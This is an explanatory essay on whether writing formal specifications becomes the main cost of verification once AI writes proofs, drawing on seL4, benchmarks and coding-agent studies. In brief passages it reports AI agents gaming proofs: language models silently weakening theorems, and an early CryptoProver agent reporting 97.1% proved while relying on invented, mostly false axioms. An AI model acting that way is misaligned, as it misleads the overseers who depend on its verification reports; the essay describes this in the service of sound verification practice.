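# The Cost of Writing a New Formal Specification for Each AI-Generated Artifact

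## Formal specifications and how their cost is spread

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program or other engineered system meets a formal specification, which is a precise statement of what it should do. Researchers began building software to help with this in the 1960s, but for decades the proofs took so much labour that few projects attempted them. The best-known success is seL4, an operating-system kernel of 8,700 lines, whose proof took 20 person-years. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) calculates that each line of the kernel required half a person-day of work and 23 lines of proof.

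AI has sharply reduced that labour. In *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), a developer of the verified compiler CertiRocq describes giving an AI agent a proof comparable to one that had taken several months by hand. The agent finished the 7,800-line proof in about 96 hours. In *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, Donaldson (2026) dates the step change to the models of late 2025. When proofs take so little labour, it becomes natural to want one for every artifact, meaning any single thing an AI system produces that someone intends to rely on, such as a program, a code change, a controller for a machine, a design or a plan. But someone still has to state what the artifact should do before anyone can prove that it does it. How useful faster proofs will be depends on whether people can write that statement once and use it for many artifacts, or must write a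 new one for each.

### A sorting function

Sorting a list of numbers is the usual teaching example, and *Insertion Sort*, a chapter of the online verified-programming textbook Software Foundations, works through it. The implementation, meaning the program itself, takes the first number off the list, sorts the rest, and puts the number back in front of the first element that is at least as large. It turns 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 into 1, 1, 3, 4, 5.

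The specification has nothing in it about inserting. It is a definition of what any correct sorting function f must achieve. For every list L:

- f(L) is in order, so that each element is less than or equal to the next; and
- f(L) is a permutation of L, so that it contains exactly the elements of L, repeats included.

Quicksort and insertion sort both meet this definition, but useless programs would too if either half were missing. A function that always returns the empty list produces ordered output, and a function that returns its input unchanged produces a permutation. It is easy to leave one half out. Livshits's *The Specification Spectrum* (Imperial College London) includes a randomised test for a sorting function. The test only compares neighbouring elements of the output, so the empty-list function would pass it.

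For whole numbers, the two halves of the specification fully determine the output, because only one list is both in order and a rearrangement of the input. For customer records sorted by surname, two Smiths may come out in either order, and anyone who needs a particular order has to add a clause.

The next step is the proof, which covers all of the infinitely many possible lists, whereas a test tries the program on only some of them. In the textbook's proof, inserting a number into an ordered list leaves the list ordered, so a sort built from insertions gives an ordered result. Inserting also neither loses nor duplicates anything, so the result is a permutation of the input.

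The last part is the proof checker, a small trusted program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. Lean is a programming language and a proof assistant, which is software for writing proofs that a machine can check. In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), says such a system needs a checking core, or kernel, of a few thousand lines of code, short enough for a person to audit completely. Because the checker rejects invalid proofs, it doesn't matter who or what wrote a proof. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark uses the term "vericoding" for the resulting division of labour, in which a person writes the specification, AI writes the program and the proof, and the checker confirms that the proof is valid.

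A small kernel can still have bugs. A June presentation by Lean (2026) lists several independent rewrites of the kernel, kept because a disagreement between two of them exposes bugs that neither would catch alone. In late July, Lean (2026) released a fix for a kernel bug that let a malicious program get a proof of any statement accepted, even a false one. One of the rewrites, nanoda, was not affected, but the bug's discoverer showed that a single proof could exploit both this bug and an unrelated one in nanoda.

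Such bugs are rare and people can fix them centrally, but Donaldson points out that no proof checker can catch a wrong specification. If the textbook had left out the permutation condition, the checker would have accepted a valid proof that the empty-list function is a correct sorter. Software Foundations notes that nobody can prove a specification is the right one, because the original requirement is an informal idea in somebody's head. The chapter quotes the computer scientist Alan Perlis: "One can't proceed from the informal to the formal by formal means." It advises stating the specification in two different ways and proving them equivalent. For example, one definition of "in order" compares neighbours and another compares every pair of positions. The proof of equivalence builds confidence, though both versions could still leave out the same thing.

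### One property, or everything the program should do

Some specifications cover a single property. Dodds, in Galois' *Specifications Don't Exist*, gives the example of the programming language Rust, whose compiler includes a "borrow checker" that guarantees a program written in the safe part of the language will not generate memory errors. The program might still do the wrong thing. Memory safety is a general property that people can state once and check on many unrelated artifacts. Functional correctness is a stronger requirement, because the program must compute what its users mean it to compute.

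A property can look close to functional correctness and still fall well short of it. de Moura reports that an AI agent rewrote zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean and proved that compressing and then decompressing any file under about a gigabyte returns the original. The theorem is valuable, but a compressor and decompressor that both leave the data unchanged would satisfy a theorem of the same form, because it doesn't require the compressed file to be smaller than the original.

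For an idea of what full functional correctness involves in practice, there is a production-grade sorter to look at. Beckert, Sanders and colleagues (2024), in *Formally Verifying an Efficient Sorter*, took a fast sorting program of some 900 lines of Java and proved six things about it:

- the output is in order;
- the output is a permutation of the input;
- the program throws no uncaught exceptions;
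- it changes no existing memory outside the array it is sorting;
- it always finishes;
- no arithmetic overflows.

The requirement that the program always finishes proved useful, because claims about its output don't help if it never produces any. The original version ran forever on an array holding the same value many times.

The top-level specification is eight lines long. About 2,500 more lines of annotations guide the verification tool through the proof, and the whole project took about four person-months. Two of the six requirements, that the program finishes and that nothing overflows, had already been defined for every Java program. The first is a default in the specification language, and the second is an optional check in the verification tool, though the team had to cap the array's length for that check to succeed. The lines about order and permutation are about sorting and are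 no use for specifying a payroll system.

### Shared cost and per-artifact cost

A shared cost is one that people incur once and spread over many artifacts. Lean, for example, took over twelve years to develop, by de Moura's account, and now has more than 250,000 installations, none of which required building it again. To amortize a shared cost is to spread it over more artifacts, so that each one bears a smaller share. A per-artifact cost recurs with every new artifact.

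For N artifacts the total cost of verification is then

C(N) = F + Σ (s + v + p)

where the sum runs over all N artifacts. F is the shared cost. For each artifact, s is the cost of writing its specification, v the cost of checking that the specification says what its author meant, and p the cost of proving that the artifact meets it. The three may differ from one artifact to the next.

The distinction between s and p matters. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) treats them as separate bottlenecks, citing the Liquid Tensor Experiment, a project to formalize a result by the mathematician Peter Scholze. Expert mathematicians on that project needed a month just to state its central intermediate theorem in Lean, not counting the time to prove it.

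The term v is easier to overlook. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from a list. Given 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, one reader would keep a single copy of the 2 and return 1, 2, 3, 4, while another would drop every number that appears more than once and return 1, 3, 4. Either reading makes a clear specification, and an AI system could write a program and a valid proof for either, but only the person who asked knows which one they wanted. Lahiri calls the difference between what a person wants and what the specification or program says the "intent gap". Checking for this gap has a cost even when writing the specification had none. The cost may be higher when an AI system wrote the specification, since the CertiRocq developer in *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* warns that language models sometimes silently weaken a theorem to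 make it easier to prove.

Some invented numbers show how the terms interact. Suppose the shared work F takes 1,000 hours, and each artifact needs 10 hours to write the specification, 5 hours to check it and 20 hours to complete the proof. Then suppose AI cuts the proof to six minutes of a person's time.

| | Artifacts (N) | Hours per proof (p) | Total hours | Average hours per artifact | Of which specification (s + v) |
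|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proofs by hand | 1,000 | 20 | 36,000 | 36 | 15 |
| Proofs by AI | 1,000 | 0.1 | 16,100 | 16.1 | 15 |
| Proofs by AI, ten times the output | 10,000 | 0.1 | 152,000 | 15.2 | 15 |

Making proofs 200 times faster cuts total verification time by only a little more than half. Producing ten times as many artifacts saves a further 0.9 hours per artifact, because the shared work is spread over more of them. Increasing output beyond that saves very little. If s, v and p are the same for every artifact, the average time is F/N + s + v + p, which approaches 15.1 hours as N grows, nearly all of it specification. The total keeps rising, and at 10,000 artifacts specification alone takes 150,000 hours.

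### The argument in four premises

The table assumes that s and v are the same for the ten-thousandth artifact as for the first. The argument for this assumption follows.

1. A proof needs a specification. Without one there is nothing to prove the artifact against.
2. New outputs need new specifications.
3. Writing a specification, and validating it, is harder and more error-prone than proving that an artifact meets it.
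4. AI does not remove the human part of that work.

If all four hold, writing specifications becomes nearly all the work of verification once proofs are easy to produce, and the total human effort grows with the number of new outputs, however easy the proofs become.

Premise 1 is the reason s is in the formula. Premise 2 is why s and v belong inside the sum, where they recur, rather than in F, where they would amortize. Premise 4 implies that they won't fall the way p has. Together, these three premises are enough to imply growth in proportion to N. Premise 3 concerns the size of s and v relative to p. The larger they are, the less anyone gains when p collapses. The worked example doesn't assume premise 3, since specifying and checking take 15 hours and a proof by hand takes 20, yet specification still ends up as almost the entire total.

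Dodds comes closest to holding all four. Writing for Galois, which does formal verification for clients, he says verification is "not difficult, merely expensive" once a good specification exists, but writing the specification is, in his experience, very difficult. If AI makes proofs abundant, he expects engineers to verify every compiler and microkernel quickly and then get stuck, because "Even Claude can't tell us what to want." Livshits, at Imperial College London, describes a "specification inversion", in which specifying a messy real-world application is often harder than writing it.

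Lahiri agrees that missing specifications are a key bottleneck and that only the user can ultimately judge whether a specification is correct. He is more hopeful about drafting, which he wants AI to take over. In the formula, he expects s to fall a long way and v to remain the hard part. Kleppmann also expects the challenge to move to specification once AI automates proof, but he disagrees with premise 3 because he considers writing a specification vastly easier than writing a proof by hand.

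Ammann rejects the conclusion for at least one class of proposals, guaranteed safe AI. These designs check an AI system's outputs against a safety specification, relative to a world model, which is a mathematical description of how those outputs affect their surroundings. In *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Ammann suggests that the costs may amortize because people can reuse the world model and the specification across AI models, which would move much of s and v out of the sum and into F.

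## When a new output needs a new specification

How much of s and v can move into the shared cost depends on how much people had decided before the AI system started work. Many artifacts build on earlier decisions, which the premise that new outputs need new specifications overlooks. An AI system may rebuild a program that already works, change how an existing program behaves, write a function that nobody had before, or produce something that isn't software, such as medical advice, a plan or a design. The specification available at the start differs in each case.

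### Rebuilding a program that already works

Anyone who translates a program into another language, speeds it up or rewrites it more cleanly already has a reference behaviour, namely whatever the old program does. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, give the example of an AI system that translates C into Rust. Their specification has two parts. The new program must be equivalent to the old one in every part of the program's state that matters, and it must be free of certain listed classes of security vulnerability. People can write the equivalence requirement once for all translations:

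for every permitted input x, new(x) = old(x)

Each job then plugs in a different pair of programs, and s falls to nearly nothing.

Translating a program from C to Rust still takes some specification work, because someone has to say which inputs are permitted and what counts as equal behavior. Two programs may print the same answer but write different log files, and whether that matters depends on who reads the logs. The requirement to match the C program can also conflict with the requirement to avoid its vulnerabilities. If the C program writes past the end of a buffer on some input, a Rust program without that vulnerability cannot behave the same way there, so someone has to exclude the input or decide what should happen instead.

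Dalrymple and colleagues give another example, in which an AI software engineer replaces buggy legacy code with a verified version. The specification is the intended function of the old code, which may differ from what the code does. The AI system has to infer that intention from the code and work it out with the software's stakeholders. So when a rewrite is also supposed to fix bugs, much of its specification can't be taken directly from the old code.

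Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a benchmark developed with the AI evaluation group METR, indicates how large a program AI can rebuild from the original's behaviour. The model can run the original program on any input and read its documentation, but cannot see its source code. Its version must reproduce the original's output exactly on hundreds or thousands of tests, about a third of them hidden. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI believes the same job would take a human engineer 2 to 17 weeks without AI.

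Nobody had to write a specification of gotree for this, because the existing program, its documentation and the example tests together "act as a precise specification", according to Epoch AI. Gotree is open source, so the model may have seen the original code in training. That is a reason to be cautious about how capable the model is, but it changes little about where the specification came from.

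The best AI-written versions of gotree passed 2,000 of the 2,001 tests. They failed an edge case in a rarely used command for handling dates, so they did not solve the task under the benchmark's rules, though Epoch AI considers them near-perfect. They also could not be proved equivalent to gotree, because they don't match it on every input. Someone would first have to decide that the date case didn't matter and write down the exception. Some of v therefore remains even when the specification is an existing program.

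MirrorCode also relies on tests. Running the old program shows the expected output for one input at a time. A proof covering all inputs would require the old program's source code and a formal semantics for its programming language, which could be reused for every program in that language.

### Changing what a program does

When someone asks for a bug fix, the old program is still a good guide to most of what the new one should do. A complete specification of the change would have two clauses:

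- for every input that the change should not affect, new(x) = old(x); and
- for every input that it should affect, new(x) meets the new requirement.

The "unchanged elsewhere" clause reuses the translation specification and takes almost no effort to write. Whoever reported the bug has to supply the new requirement and specify which inputs are affected.

In *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests*, Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues wrote new specifications for six real bugs from SWE-Bench, a benchmark of 2,294 problems from public software projects. In all six cases, the buggy code passed the project's own tests. The team wrote each specification in Lean from the bug report, then proved that the repaired code satisfied it and that the buggy code did not.

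One of the bugs was in SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics. A derangement of a list is a rearrangement that leaves no element in its original place. SymPy's function for generating derangements compared each candidate with a sorted copy of the list instead of the list itself. Given the list 1, 0, it accepted 1, 0 as a derangement even though no element had moved, because 1, 0 differs from the sorted list 0, 1 at both positions. The mistake made no difference on lists that were already sorted. The Lean specification is a single statement that any candidate the function accepts differs from the original list at every position.

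A function that rejects every candidate would also satisfy this statement. Amrollahi and colleagues say this is deliberate, because each specification targets only the faulty behavior. The "unchanged elsewhere" clause would fill part of the gap, because the old function correctly accepted derangements of sorted lists and a new function that rejected them would fail. Nobody would need to know what a derangement is to write that clause. For unsorted lists, someone would still have to add that the function must accept every true derangement.

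The six specifications have a median length of 28 lines. The team measures the work of writing them in lines, not hours, and describes it as roughly proportional to the effort of understanding the bug. The 28-line median is probably a favourable figure, because the team picked the six for clarity from about twenty attempts, and some of the others relied on simplifying assumptions that did not carry over to the surrounding code. All six also come from mathematical and scientific libraries, where the right answer often already has a mathematical definition. The team names code that spans several files, keeps state or runs concurrently as the main open problem.

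Amrollahi and colleagues respond to the objection that specifications take too much work by arguing that a benchmark's creators write each one once and reuse it for every model tested, so the work looks small by the tenth evaluation. This is true of a benchmark, where many models attempt the same bug, but a working project fixes the bug only once. They also observe that developers can reuse a specification word for word for a later bug in the same module, and this does apply to ordinary development. Any future version of the derangement function would have to satisfy the same statement, so specifications would accumulate much as regression tests do, with each change adding a short requirement and inheriting the old ones.

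### Writing something new

With no old program to compare against, the specification has to come from whoever wants the new function. Sometimes that function implements a published standard, which can serve as a ready-made specification. For everything else, the difficulty depends on what sort of system it is. Dodds, in his article for Galois, lists five marks of the most useful formal specifications:

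- **Mathematically clean:** a fairly simple set of mathematical ideas is enough to write it.
- **Easy to reason about:** people or tools can study the specification to understand the system.
- **Encapsulated:** the system has a clear inside and outside, and the specification describes what happens at the boundary.
- **Broadly agreed upon:** designers and users accept that the system should match it.
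- **Stable under change:** the system can evolve without much change to the specification.

The sorting function has all five. Dodds says compilers, cryptographic libraries, parsers and microkernels fit them very naturally too, and those are the areas where formal verification has had its successes. He considers these areas a tiny and unrepresentative niche.

The stability of a specification most directly affects how much specification work each artifact needs. A compiler turns source code into a program the machine can run, and its specification is roughly that the compiled program behaves as the source code defines. A thousand improvements to the compiler may need a thousand new proofs, but they all share that specification. In less stable systems, the intended behavior changes. When Dodds's team told clients that a system didn't match its specification, a typical answer was that they had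 changed it six months earlier.

Dodds's main example of a system that is harder to specify than it looks is PDF. The format has a well-maintained standard, a huge number of example files and many programs that read them. Galois spent several years trying to formalize it under SafeDocs, a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA. The company worked closely with the PDF Association, which maintains the standard, and built a new language, DaeDaLus, for describing document formats. By his account, the resulting specification matched neither what real PDF readers do nor what the team thought they should do.

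PDF readers compete to open faulty files, because when a file won't open, people blame the reader and not the program that produced the file. Every reader therefore tries to repair faulty files, but each does it slightly differently, so two readers can interpret the same file in different ways. In any large collection, some files clearly follow the standard and some are clearly malformed to attack the reader, but Dodds's team could not say whether the majority were good or bad.

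From cases like this he concludes that specifications don't exist outside a few domains, and he thinks there is reason to believe that no precise and coherent one can be written. This is a stronger claim than "each new output needs its own specification", which would only mean repeating the work of writing one. If no specification is possible, nobody can prove the artifact functionally correct, however much work they do.

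The PDF case supports the stronger claim for PDF, but it is weaker evidence about new code. Many organisations built PDF readers independently over many years and never agreed on how to handle faulty files. A function that an AI system writes for one team has no such history, so the team can simply decide what it should do. Although the PDF format as a whole lacks a specification, someone who wants a faster copy of one particular reader can use that reader's behaviour as the specification.

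Dodds's conversations with clients carry over better. When his team asked whether a specification should allow some behaviour, the client hadn't thought about the situation. The team then pointed out that allowing it would mean permitting something else as well. The client hadn't thought about that either, and asked how long this was going to take. These clients could presumably have reached an answer with more time, so s is large but not infinite. Galois also acknowledges in its article that most systems obey some formal specification for some core functionality, and that the easy domains are easy only because of half a century of work on specification tools. The evidence therefore favours the more modest premise that, for most new functions, someone has to write a new specification, which means making decisions that people have so far avoided.

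### Advice, plans and designs

Outputs that aren't software usually have no reference behaviour and no standard formal language. Dalrymple and colleagues sketch several specifications for such outputs. For an AI system that diagnoses diseases, the specification is that it should diagnose precisely and recommend effective treatment. For one that designs climate interventions, it is that the climate should stay stable and ecosystems healthy. Turning these prose aims into mathematics would require a model of the human body or of the climate, and definitions of words like "effective" and "healthy".

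The specification for a self-driving car is further along. In the paper, it is a "rulebook", a set of formal rules with an ordering among them, plus a smaller core of rules that must still hold when the car leaves the conditions it was designed for. The specification for a data-centre manager also looks tractable, because it covers business agreements, legal caps on computing and protection against break-ins, and people already write much of this down in some detail.

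Each of these specifications would cover many outputs. One would cover every diagnosis the medical system gives, and another every journey the car makes. Likewise, an AI system that screens orders for synthetic DNA and other biological sequences applies the same rule to every order, which is to refuse anything that could help produce a pathogen or a toxin. So the premise that each new output needs its own specification fits this group badly. The harder problem is getting the first specification, which exists only as prose in medicine and climate, and also for a chatbot that should never give harmful advice.

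A new plan may need only part of its specification rewritten, because the goal changes from plan to plan while the safety specification can stay the same. Automated planners, which are much older than language models, can produce plans that reach a stated goal and satisfy a formal safety specification. Classical planners require a world model in which every action has a predictable outcome and every fact is either true or false, but researchers have extended them to uncertain settings.

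### What coding agents produce

How much the premise matters for software depends on how much code AI writes and what that code is for. AI writes a lot of code. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written* reports that AI generates three-quarters of Google's new code, up from half in the fall of 2025, and that human developers review it.

*Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) searched more than 180 million code repositories for traces of coding agents, which are AI systems that write and change code with little supervision. In projects with at least one commit (a saved set of changes) attributed to an agent, agents' share of commits rose from 1.6% in December 2025 to 6.7% in March 2026. The true share is higher because many agents leave no trace.

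Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* that 72 to 76% of GitHub projects started after late August 2025 use coding agents, compared with 26 to 33% of older projects. They counted only projects with at least 100 commits, which may over-represent heavy users of agents.

The number of changes is less certain. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) collected 7.8 million commits that about 185,000 people made with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, over 13 months. Khosravani and Mockus found about 1.7 million over roughly the same period. Estimates of N for a single tool therefore differ by a factor of more than four, but even the lower estimate is far more commits than people could specify by hand at several hours each.

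Two studies sorted agents' work by purpose. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (Rahman, Rabbi and Zibran, 2026) tabulated 33,596 pull requests (proposed changes that a project's maintainers can merge or reject) that five agents had submitted by August 2025. *Agentic Much?* (2026), an earlier study by Robbes's team, classified a random sample of 790 Claude Code commits. The table groups both studies' categories by how much of a specification each change starts with.

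| Purpose of the change | What already fixes the behaviour | Pull requests, five agents | Commits, Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refactoring, speed, style | The old program | 8% | 11% |
| Bug fixes | The old program, outside the bug | 24% | 30% |
| New features | Often nothing; sometimes a published standard | 43% | 36% |
| Documentation | No behaviour to specify | 12% | 11% |
| Tests | The program they test | 7% | 5% |
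| Builds, dependencies, other chores | Mostly the old program | 6% | 7% |

Refactoring means reorganising code without changing what it does, so equivalence to the old program is a complete specification for it. Only about a tenth of the agents' changes are refactoring. New features are the largest group in both samples. *Agentic Much?* compares its sample with a study of human developers, for whom features made up 17% of commits and chores 31%. Agents work on new features, which have the least existing specification, about twice as often as people do.

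These labels are crude. A "feature" is often an addition to a program that should otherwise behave as before, so the "unchanged elsewhere" clause covers part of it. One change can also belong to several categories. *AgentPack* (2025), a dataset of changes that agents and people made together, includes a Claude Code change that counts as a bug fix, a new feature and a refactoring.

In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026) get a different ranking. Among 9,428 pull requests to popular Python projects, they find that documentation, dependency updates and tests are the most common tasks, which would leave less new behaviour to specify. But this ranking doesn't show that features are rare, because their 24 topics split new features across headings such as user interface, cloud and LLM integration, while keeping documentation under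 one.

The mix also depends on whether researchers look at pull requests or direct commits. The agent Devin produces both, and Khosravani and Mockus classified them the same way. Features made up 45% of its pull requests but only 21% of its commits from December 2025 to April 2026, while fixes made up 27% of the pull requests and 46% of the commits. The split between features and fixes is therefore unsettled, but their combined share varies much less. It is 72% for Devin's pull requests, 67% for its commits, and 67% and 66% in the two samples in the table. Roughly two-thirds of agents' changes alter what a program does, and each of those needs at least one new statement of what the program should now do.

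If a bug fix typically needed 28 lines of Lean to specify, the 8,106 fixes among the pull requests that Rahman and colleagues studied would need about 227,000 lines, and the 14,450 features would add to that total. Reviewers left no written comments on 90.6% of the pull requests in that dataset. Some may have read the code closely and found nothing to say, but the same projects seem unlikely to write a page of logic by hand for every fix.

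## Whether specifying costs more than proving

The third premise is that specifying an artifact is harder than proving it correct. When people wrote proofs by hand, proving took far more of the recorded effort. The seL4 team spent about four person-months writing the kernel's abstract specification, which describes what each system call does but not how. Proving that the kernel meets this specification took 11 person-years, about 33 times as much effort.

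About nine of the 20 person-years usually quoted for seL4 went into proof tools and libraries that other projects could reuse. In the formula for total cost, those nine belong in F and the other 11 in p. The blogger microkerneldude complains in *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (2025) that authors keep repeating the 20-year figure, along with a count of 200,000 lines of proof that includes machine-generated ones. People wrote 165,000 of those lines. With the corrected numbers, each line of the kernel needed 19 lines of proof and a little over a quarter of a person-day, compared with the 23 lines and half a day that Kleppmann calculated.

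Four person-months probably understates the work of specifying. During the first stage of the proof, the team made some 300 changes to the abstract specification and 200 to a more detailed one beneath it. About half of these changes fixed errors in the algorithms or the design, so some of the hours recorded as proof were spent on specification. The team also spent about two person-years on a Haskell prototype of the kernel, from which a translator generated the detailed specification. Counting the prototype and the translator as specification work brings the total to about 31 person-months, and the proof still took four times as much work.

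Microkerneldude also gives line counts for six verified systems, two of them anonymous. People wrote the proofs for the first three step by step, while an automated solver did much of the proof search for the others.

| System | Proof method | Lines of code | Lines of specification | Lines of proof | Proof lines per specification line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | By hand | 8,500 | 4,900 | 165,000 | 34 |
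| CertiKOS | By hand | 6,500 | 1,400 | 95,000 | 68 |
| SeKVM | By hand | 3,800 | 1,700 | 24,000 | 14 |
| Ironclad | Solver | 7,000 | 3,500 | 33,000 | 9.5 |
| Anonymous X | Solver | 500 | 600 | 5,000 | 8.3 |
| Anonymous Y | Solver | 4,600 | 2,300 | 11,000 | 4.6 |

The post warns against using such ratios to rank projects by efficiency, because a more complete specification needs a longer proof. Here it's enough that the proof is several times longer than the specification in every row.

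The gap also seems to widen as systems grow. Matichuk, Murray and colleagues (2015) found in *Empirical Study Towards a Leading Indicator for Cost of Formal Software Verification* that proof length rises with the square of the size of the statement being proved. They studied 15,018 lemmas (intermediate theorems) from seL4 and a public archive of proofs, according to Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Measurement and Estimation*. The result is intuitive, according to Microkerneldude, because proving that code preserves a property means considering all the state that could affect the property and all the code that could change that state.

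Klein, Andronick and colleagues add in a later review, *Provably Trustworthy Systems* (2017), that the person-weeks spent on a proof rise in proportion to its length, so effort may follow the same square law. They treat this only as an indication. The fit is usually much weaker unless one ignores definitions that appear in a statement but never in its proof. In a wider study of the archive, the square law held well for only about 50 of 200 entries, though software proofs were prominent among the entries it fit.

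Suppose the square law is roughly right, so that proving a specification of size S takes time aS², and that writing it takes time bS. Proving then takes longer than specifying whenever S is larger than b/a. With hand proofs, seL4 was far above that threshold. AI reduces a, which raises the threshold, so if proofs become 200 times faster, the threshold becomes 200 times larger. Nobody has shown that AI-written proofs follow the same law, so this gives only the direction of the change.

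### Proofs written by AI

Kleppmann predicted in December 2025 that AI would bring formal verification into ordinary software engineering. He argued that for most systems, the bugs a proof would remove are expected to cost less than the proof, perhaps partly because users, not developers, bear the cost of bugs. If AI wrote the proofs, that comparison would change. He expected proof writing to become fully automated within a few years, and for small programs that already have a specification, this happened in less than a year.

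The best-known example is the verification of curve25519-dalek, a cryptographic library that the messaging app Signal uses, by Sun, Fong and colleagues (2026) in *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries*. Inc. Russia reported it as a verification of Signal's protocol, which an AI tool had completed in half a day for under $500 when the same job had taken three specialists five months. Verifying the protocol itself is the goal of Signal Shot, a separate project that Lean's developers are running with Signal and the Beneficial AI Foundation.

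People wrote the specification, which consisted of a contract for each of the library's public functions stating what must be true before the function runs and what it then guarantees. Sun and colleagues gave their system, CryptoProver, these contracts and a trusted library of definitions, arithmetic facts and axioms. They also chose the order in which to tackle the modules. CryptoProver, running on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, wrote everything between the contracts and the trusted library in 11.4 hours, at a cost of $466.99.

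Sun and colleagues warn that the 11.4 hours and the five months are not directly comparable. The five months measure calendar time, not working hours, and the 11.4 hours began only after people had supplied all the inputs. They expect that human effort fell a great deal but say their figures don't measure by how much.

The only specifications CryptoProver wrote were internal ones, which state intermediate claims about helper functions. Nobody has to check that these match anyone's intentions, because a wrong one can't weaken the top-level contracts. In the formula, they are part of p. The seL4 team had done similar work by hand, proving more than 150 invariants, which are facts that stay true however the kernel runs. Invariants took 80% of the effort in the first and larger stage of that proof, so they are a big part of the work that AI has made much easier.

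It stays cheap only if the AI system cannot change the contracts or add assumptions. An early version of CryptoProver banned new assumptions only in its prompt. It reported proving 97.1% of the library, but an audit found that 11 of the proofs relied on axioms the agent had invented, ten of them false. The team replaced the prompt's rules with automatic checks. In a fresh session, the same model proved corrected versions of all 11 claims for $45.

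For a second library, which implements the ChaCha20 cipher, Sun and colleagues wrote a formal version of the published standard and validated it independently. The AI system then completed the proofs in 15 minutes for $4.14. Writing and validating the specification almost certainly took longer, even with a standard to work from.

### What proof benchmarks measure

Most benchmarks in this area also give the model a specification. *P³* (2026) lists seven earlier benchmarks by what the model must produce. Three require only a proof, two require code and a proof, and only two, Verina and Clever, also require the specification. High scores on the other five are evidence that p has fallen, but not evidence about s or v.

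VeriContest, a set of about a thousand competitive-programming problems in Rust, tests coding, specifying and proving separately. When it came out in May 2026, the best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, wrote correct code on its first attempt for 92% of the problems and an acceptable specification for 48%. Given both the code and an expert-reviewed specification, it produced a proof for only 14%. At that point, proving was still the hardest of the three tasks for AI.

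By October, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues had a proof for every VeriContest problem (*Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, 2026). They translated the programs and specifications into Lean, which produced 1,325 theorems. Claude Opus 5.5 proved all of them in about 35 hours for $1,792. The median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20, and the hardest group cost only about three times as much per proof as the easiest. When a cheaper model tried each theorem first in a second run, the recorded cost fell to $0.48 per proof.

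The switch to Lean doesn't account for most of the improvement. Serbanuta and colleagues also tested Opus 5.5 under the benchmark's original rules on the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs, and it solved all but one.

Even in this project, checking specifications was harder to automate than checking proofs. Lean checked every proof, but the benchmark's test suites could confirm only 658 of the 1,007 translated specifications. For most of the rest, the team relied on reviews by an AI agent, which checked only a sample of some groups. The reviews found no errors.

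Larger projects are still harder to prove than competitive-programming problems, which are short and self-contained. In *Vero*, Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark from 43 real software repositories, with 2,705 manually reviewed specifications. The strongest agent they tested in August fully solved 27 of the 43 when it had to write both code and proofs. Failures were concentrated in specifications that connect several modules. Agents tended to work on each specification separately instead of building the shared lemmas they needed.

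For production cryptography, *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) puts the average cost of verification at a few dollars per line of Rust. At three dollars a line, code the length of seL4 would cost about $26,000. A kernel would probably cost more because, as microkerneldude points out, almost every part of seL4 is connected to every other. But even many times that amount would be small compared with the cost of 11 person-years of work.

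### Where people's time goes now

In *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, Dalal describes how people divided their time between specifying and proving in one project. He and his colleagues at the company Succinct used Claude to formalize in Lean the main theorems from about 30 pages of new, unreviewed cryptographic arguments. Experts often take ten times as long to formalize a proof as to write it on paper, but this project took people only one to two times as long as writing the paper had.

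Most of that time went into the theorem statements and definitions, which people reviewed over dozens of iterations, while Claude produced the proofs largely by itself. Dalal concludes that the statements were harder than the proofs and recommends writing the statements by hand in future. So the third premise held for this project, but only because p had fallen sharply. Under the old ratio of ten to one, the statements would have been at most about a fifth of the work, unless Claude had also made them much quicker to write.

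Category Labs, which develops the Monad blockchain, reports that in July 2025 it needed four person-weeks to prove one important property by hand. It now thinks AI agents could cut this to less than one person-week. It says that understanding whether a theorem states the right thing is increasingly the human bottleneck.

In elapsed time, though, Category Labs still finds specifications much quicker to produce than proofs, which often take its agents days of machine time with little supervision. Specification will therefore take more time than proving for a team that counts only its own hours, but may not for one that waits for a finished proof before a release.

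### Short statements and long ones

Some statements still take far less work to write than to prove. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of Claude. The proof is roughly 17 million lines of Lean, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. The non-profit that develops Lean ran the proof through the checker and announced the next day that it had "full confidence" in the result.

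The Riemann hypothesis is that every zero of the Riemann zeta function, except those at the negative even integers, has real part 1/2. Lean's mathematical library already defines the zeta function, so the formal statement takes only a few lines. The proof is therefore millions of times longer than the statement, compared with 34 times for seL4. Bernhard Riemann had also stated the hypothesis in 1859, and mathematicians have agreed on the wording since.

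Klein and colleagues make the same point with Fermat's Last Theorem and the Four Colour Theorem, and note that a program could encode such a problem. So no formula can use the size of a specification to predict how much work every proof will take. But few programs that people want verified contain a famous open problem. Cade Metz writes in the New York Times that software is much messier than mathematics, whose rules have been settled for centuries.

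The "specification inversion" that Livshits describes applies to messy applications. He thinks their specifications are often longer and harder to write than the applications themselves, though he offers no measurements. One reason he gives is that programmers working without AI develop a specification in their heads as they write the code, so they never write one as a separate step.

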